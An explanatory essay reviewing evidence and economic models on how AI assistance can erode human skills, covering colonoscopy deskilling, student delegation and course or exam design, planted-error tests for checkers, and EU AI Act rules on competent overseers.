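The evidence on the less experienced doctors in Norway covers a longer period. Their phases before and after AI were about 17 months apart on average, and their detection without AI did not clearly rise or fall. AI could still have held them back, because doctors who never used it might have improved over those months. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies, so the Norwegian doctors may not have improved much even without AI.

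All of these doctors had also done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so the trial does not show what happens to someone who learns with AI from the first examination. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) pooled randomised trials and found that AI helps trainees detect more adenomas. That finding is about trainees working with AI and gives little evidence of what they could do without it.

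### Fewer juniors to train

A profession can also lose skill because fewer people enter it. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 per cent relative fall in young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations. The figure comes from American payroll records, which the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen analysed in 2025. Older workers in the same occupations fared better.

AI is not the only possible cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, shortly before the decline began, and many technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found the decline after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. But this adjustment cannot rule out causes that hit junior programmers harder than others at the same firm, such as the firm cancelling new projects it would have hired them for.

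Margondai and colleagues report that a shift towards judgement and oversight is "barely visible in field labor-market data". If AI were already turning workers into supervisors, demand for people who can check its output should be rising.

### Working unaided and catching the machine's errors

The colonoscopy studies' main results are about how well doctors work without AI. Beane's study is about whether trainees learn to operate, and hiring records measure neither skill nor oversight. The instrument faults in Casner's experiment come closest to testing whether people can catch a machine's errors, because pilots had to realise that their instruments were wrong and work out which to trust. But the false readings came from failed instruments, not from bad decisions by a computer.

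In colonoscopy, however, catching AI's errors takes much the same skill as working unaided, because a doctor can find a growth that AI has missed only by searching for it. Suppose a group of patients has 100 adenomas, AI marks 80 of them, and the doctor accepts all of those marks. If the doctor can find 60 per cent of adenomas unaided, including 60 per cent of the 20 that AI misses, the doctor and AI together find 92. If the doctor's unaided rate falls by a fifth, to 48 per cent, they find about 90.

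The same loss of skill therefore leads doctors to miss 12 more adenomas when AI is off but only about two more when it is on. A hospital that recorded only results with AI would hardly notice that its doctors had become worse at catching what AI misses. Doctors must also reject AI's false alarms, which requires telling an adenoma from harmless tissue. Neither Budzyń and colleagues nor Pedersen and colleagues reported how often doctors caught AI's misses or its false alarms.

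## Course design, exams and work rules that keep people learning

Students who get full marks for AI's work see little reason to do their homework themselves. Hospitals may also neglect to have doctors practise without AI if they only measure how well doctors perform with it. Teachers and employers can respond by rewarding practice more, withholding AI some of the time, or testing what people can do alone.

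### Tasks that students would rather do themselves

Davies models a short-sighted student who cares about the quality of today's work and ignores the skill it builds. The teacher can change only the tasks. Some are effort-intensive, such as differentiating a page of polynomials with a rule the teacher has supplied. Others are skill-intensive, such as building a workable economic model, where the hard part is knowing which method to use. The student's payoff from working is:

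Payoff = π × x^η × s^(1 − η) − x²/2

Here x is effort, s is skill, π is how much the student values the output, and η, between 0 and 1, is the task's effort intensity. The last term is the burden of effort. A student who delegates gets π times the AI's output and carries no burden. Skill grows in proportion to effort.

With π = 1 and η = 0.5, a novice with a skill of 1 does best with an effort of 0.63, which gives a payoff of about 0.60. A student with a skill of 5 gets about 1.74 from the same task, because the same effort produces more with a good method. If AI's output is worth 1, only the novice gets a higher payoff by using it.

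If AI's output is worth 0.8, the novice still delegates this task. The teacher can get the novice to work by assigning a more skill-intensive task. At η = 0.1, working is worth 0.84 to the novice, but the novice puts in an effort of only 0.30, less than half of what they would have put into the original task without AI. The new task is attractive because it takes little effort, which also makes it poor practice.

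The table gives the most effort that any task can draw from this novice.

| Value of AI's output | Highest effort intensity the novice will accept | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 1 or more | None | 0 |

Better AI therefore reduces how much even an excellent teacher can get the novice to learn. The loss compounds because a student who gains less skill from one task is less willing to work on the next.

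### Where redesign stops working

The last row of the table shows the model's limit. Once AI's output is worth as much as the novice's skill, no choice of task works, and Davies sees no alternative to keeping AI away from the student, for example by having students work in person without devices. Higher stakes could help in principle. If the novice valued output at π = 2.5, a task that depended on effort alone would be worth 3.1 to the novice, compared with 2.5 for delegating to an AI with an output of 1. But that gain comes from trying harder and producing more than the AI, which earns nothing extra if AI's work already gets full marks.

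Davies also assumes that AI does equally well on every kind of task, and acknowledges that assigning skill-intensive tasks could backfire if AI did better on those. That could well happen, since AI can now find proofs that mathematicians had failed to find. Students asked to choose a method may now let AI choose it for them.

The outlook is better for students who use AI to speed up their own work. In an extension of the model, better AI makes effort more productive but also makes delegation more tempting. In one example, doubling the AI's quality lowers the skill a student gains over a course of five tasks from 1.38 to 1.13, but raises the gain over 20 tasks from 6.20 to 7.01. The student learns more slowly at first, then faster once skilled enough to use the AI well. *Artificial or Human Intelligence?* (2025) reaches a less hopeful conclusion about advanced students. In its model, more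 accurate AI weakens the incentive to learn for students who have it solve problems and leaves it unchanged for those who use it as a helper. Both models imply that beginners lose the most.

A real class has both stronger and weaker students. Davies notes that a teacher might get more total learning by designing the course for the stronger students and letting the weaker ones delegate their work to AI, which would widen the gap between them.

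### Supervised exams

Students who can't use AI in a supervised exam can still use it on their homework. Whether the exam leads them to do the homework themselves depends on how much of the grade it carries. In the earlier example, an assignment takes 10 units of effort, and its grade is worth 8 and the skill 5. Suppose the teacher moves part of the grade to an exam that only students who did the assignment can pass. A student can still get the homework part of the grade by using AI, so they do the work only if the exam part and the skill are together worth more than 10. The exam must therefore carry more than 62.5 per cent of the grade.

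The timing of an exam also affects whether students do the work themselves. A present-biased student who counts every future benefit at half its value puts a later exam that decides the whole grade at 4 and the skill at 2.5, and still delegates. If the exam is on the same day, it counts at its full value of 8, which brings the total to 10.5, and the student does the work.

Even a test on the same day may not stop students from letting AI do their work. Many of the Turkish students with GPT Base copied answers just before an exam, not realising that they were learning less, and the Chinese students delegated homework despite monthly exams. Frequent tests might correct such misjudgements by showing students early how little they can do alone, but only if students connect a bad result with their use of AI.

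Teachers at Brown University have had similar trouble. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams* (2026), the economist Sylvia Kuo suspected AI use even on homework graded for effort. Scores on Kuo's exams fell in the last year, although the content had stayed roughly the same for more than a decade. According to Why Evolution Is True's *AI leads to massive cheating at Brown* (2026), a professor in another Brown course suspected that students had used ChatGPT on a test and announced an in-class final exam. Eighteen students then dropped the course and nine chose not to take the final. Some may have had other reasons, and the professor could not prove cheating. An exam announced after students have skipped the practice can only show what they haven't learned, so teachers need to announce it at the start of the course.

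Some teachers combine exams with a ban on AI. Stanford's *Economic Analysis I* prohibits AI on problem sets and scores them in a way meant to emphasise learning and preparation for in-person exams. If a wrong but honest attempt gets as much credit as a right answer, students have much less reason to use AI, though Kuo's experience suggests that some will still delegate the work to it.

Rojas and colleagues (2025) compared a course section that banned AI with one that allowed it and trained students to use it. Students in the AI section scored no higher on exams but rated the course more highly. The comparison was small, so it could have missed a modest effect in either direction. None of these cases isolates the effect of giving supervised exams more weight. MIT's move to letter grades comes closest. Copying halved, but MIT changed the homework software at the same time.

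### Harder courses and higher standards

Teachers can also change how hard it is to earn a grade. *The Carrot or the Stick?* (Adilov and Cline, 2026) models an easy course in which effort brings a high grade (the carrot) and a difficult course in which students have to work hard just to pass (the stick). In the model, students put in less effort as AI improves, and beyond a certain level of AI capability, the difficult course no longer motivates them to work hard.

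An example with invented numbers shows why. If a pass is worth 12 to a student and cheating with AI secures it at an expected penalty of 5, cheating leaves the student with 7. A course that requires 4 units of honest work leaves 8, so the student does the work. A course that requires 10 units leaves only 2, so the student cheats. A teacher who responds to AI by making homework harder may therefore push students towards cheating. If better AI is also harder to detect and the expected penalty falls to 3, cheating leaves 9, and students will cheat even in the easier course.

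Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) found in *Easy A's, Less Pay* that students whose teachers inflated average grades later had lower test scores, were less likely to finish high school or go to college, and earned less. Teachers who were lenient only about who passed did no such lasting harm. Offering high grades as an incentive should therefore help only if students still have to earn them. A teacher who mistakes AI's work for a student's own also inflates grades, but unknowingly, unlike the teachers in the study, who chose to be generous.

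Grades also motivate students because employers draw conclusions from them. *Sorting and Grading* (2022) shows that the most motivating pass mark depends on students' ability. A lenient pass mark works better when most students are able, because a student who fails probably did not try. When few are able, a strict one works better because passing shows effort. Neither result is a reliable sign of effort if students can use AI to pass without trying.

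*Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) proposes to give AI's work a baseline grade and to award extra marks only for beating it by a set margin. This rewards advanced students who can improve on AI's work. But if AI scores 80 on an assignment, a beginner who improves from 50 to 70 through practice gets no extra marks. The standard would also rise with each new AI system, so more students would fall below it.

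### Explaining the work

A student who has to explain a piece of work has a reason to understand it, even if AI produced it. In Davies's terms, explaining one's reasoning makes a task more skill-intensive. A written explanation is no longer enough, because AI can write that too, but students can't easily delegate a live conversation to AI. Chirikov's data on Texas grades are indirect evidence, since courses with many oral presentations did not have the grade increase seen in courses based on writing and coding.

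Researchers now face a similar test. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each submission needs a video in which an author explains the work. A video is a weaker test than a conversation, because an author can read out an AI-written script and nobody can interrupt with a question. STOC's public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in earlier years, though there might have been more without the video rule.

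A teacher who questions 200 students for 15 minutes each needs 50 hours. Questioning a random sample takes less time, but the smaller the sample, the larger the penalty for failing has to be. In the assignment example, doing the work leaves the student 3 units better off, and delegating it leaves the student 8 better off if nobody checks. If a student who fails the conversation loses only the grade, the teacher must question more than 62.5 per cent of students to deter delegating. If the student also faces a penalty of 12, for a total loss of 20, the teacher needs to question just over a quarter, which takes about 13 hours. The larger penalty also does more harm to an honest student who fails because of nerves.

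### Working alone first

Teachers can require students to try the work themselves before using AI. Glass recommended this for answers on the internet, and Bastani's guarded tutor, which withheld solutions, avoided most of the harm of GPT Base. But in the experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke, students did better with unrestricted access to an AI tutor than when they had to read first, and access did not reduce their reading. A compulsory delay probably helps most where students would otherwise skip the attempt, and can hold back those who would try anyway.

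Davies's extension suggests staging access over a whole course instead. In the example with 20 tasks, the better AI reduces effort on the first six tasks and increases it afterwards. A teacher who withheld the better AI for those six tasks and then allowed it would avoid the early drop in effort and keep the later increase. But the teacher would need to control what students use at home.

Practice on simulated cases is easier to control. A teacher can give programming students an AI-written program with planted errors, which would restore some of the debugging practice that Shen and Tamkin's AI users missed. A hospital can use old scans with known outcomes, including rare cases that a trainee might not meet for years. The value of such practice depends on how closely it resembles the job. In the model by Catalini and colleagues, simulations fully replace lost routine work only if they teach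 as much per hour as that work did. The airline pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better on the faults in Casner's study, which is discouraging, though they were not randomly assigned to that practice.

### Keeping human checkers in practice

Employers can also have experienced workers do some of their work without AI, but this may do more harm than good. In the earlier example, a doctor finds 60 per cent of adenomas without AI and 92 per cent with it. Suppose that without practice the doctor's unaided rate would fall to 48 per cent, and that doing one examination in ten without AI would prevent this.

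| Policy | Found when AI is available | Found when AI is down |
|---|---|---|
| AI in every examination | 90% | 48% |
| One examination in ten without AI | 89% | 60% |

Patients do slightly worse under the practice policy while AI is running, and much better when it fails. The policy increases the number of adenomas found overall only if AI is unavailable in more than about one examination in 16. Both this policy and making AI's advice less precise give today's patients worse care to build skill that helps later patients.

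The hospital could avoid that by having the doctor search first and showing AI's marks only afterwards. The doctor would practise on every patient and AI would still catch some of what the doctor missed, though each examination would take longer. The doctor might also search less carefully, knowing that AI will check afterwards.

The one-in-ten figure is an assumption and may be far too low. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without AI. If their detection rate fell because they lost skill, even that much practice did not prevent the loss.

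Regular tests can show whether practice is working. An employer can plant errors in AI's output and record how many a checker catches and how often they object to correct work. Planted errors also give checkers a reason to keep looking when real errors are rare. But short tests are imprecise. With 20 planted errors, a checker who catches 80 per cent in the long run will score between 65 and 95 per cent about 19 times out of 20. Pilots who stopped flying lost their thinking skills faster than their handling skills, so tests should focus on diagnosing problems and deciding what to do.

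Better incentives can help without any training, but Huang and colleagues show that stronger incentives do not always benefit the employer. In their main example, a worker who is poor at checking AI's work delegates without checking and gets 65 per cent of tasks right. For one such worker, raising the reward for a right result from 8 to 18 makes checking worthwhile, and the worker then catches about a fifth of AI's errors and gets 71 per cent right. With a reward of 28, the worker goes back to doing everything by hand and gets 75 per cent right, but the employer loses the time AI had saved.

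### Competent overseers under European law

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, applies stricter rules to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use these systems will have to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

The rules for many of these systems were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research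 service updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by October 2026.

The same regulation weakened a broader duty to train staff who work with AI. Employers must now support their staff's AI literacy but do not have to guarantee any particular level. The updated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the requirement for competent overseers did not change.

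Article 26 does not say how to measure competence or mention practice without AI, so an organisation could comply on paper even if its overseers rarely catch errors. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. Overseers' scores at catching planted errors would be much better evidence.

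For systems that identify people, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match, according to Blue Note Logic's *Deployers's obligations*. If each independently catches half of the errors, together they catch three-quarters. If both learned the job by approving the same AI's matches, they may miss the same errors.

### Paying for skills that may lose their value

All these remedies take time away from other work. Chirikov told Times Higher Education (*Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed' degrees*) that redesigning assessment is "difficult and time-consuming", partly because good practice differs between disciplines. Bans also stop students from using AI in ways that help them learn, and a timed exam without devices cannot test whether someone can carry out a long project.

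A teacher or employer may also preserve a skill that nobody will need. Suppose training costs 100 and will be worth 250 if checkers still use the skill in ten years, but nothing otherwise. The training is worthwhile only if the chance that they will still use it is above 40 per cent. That chance is hard to estimate while AI is improving so fast. For skills that take years to build, stopping too early is usually the worse mistake, because an employer can cancel a practice programme in a day but takes longer to replace experienced people. A school that stops teaching students to format references can restart within a term, but a profession that stops training people to diagnose faults may also lose those who could teach it.
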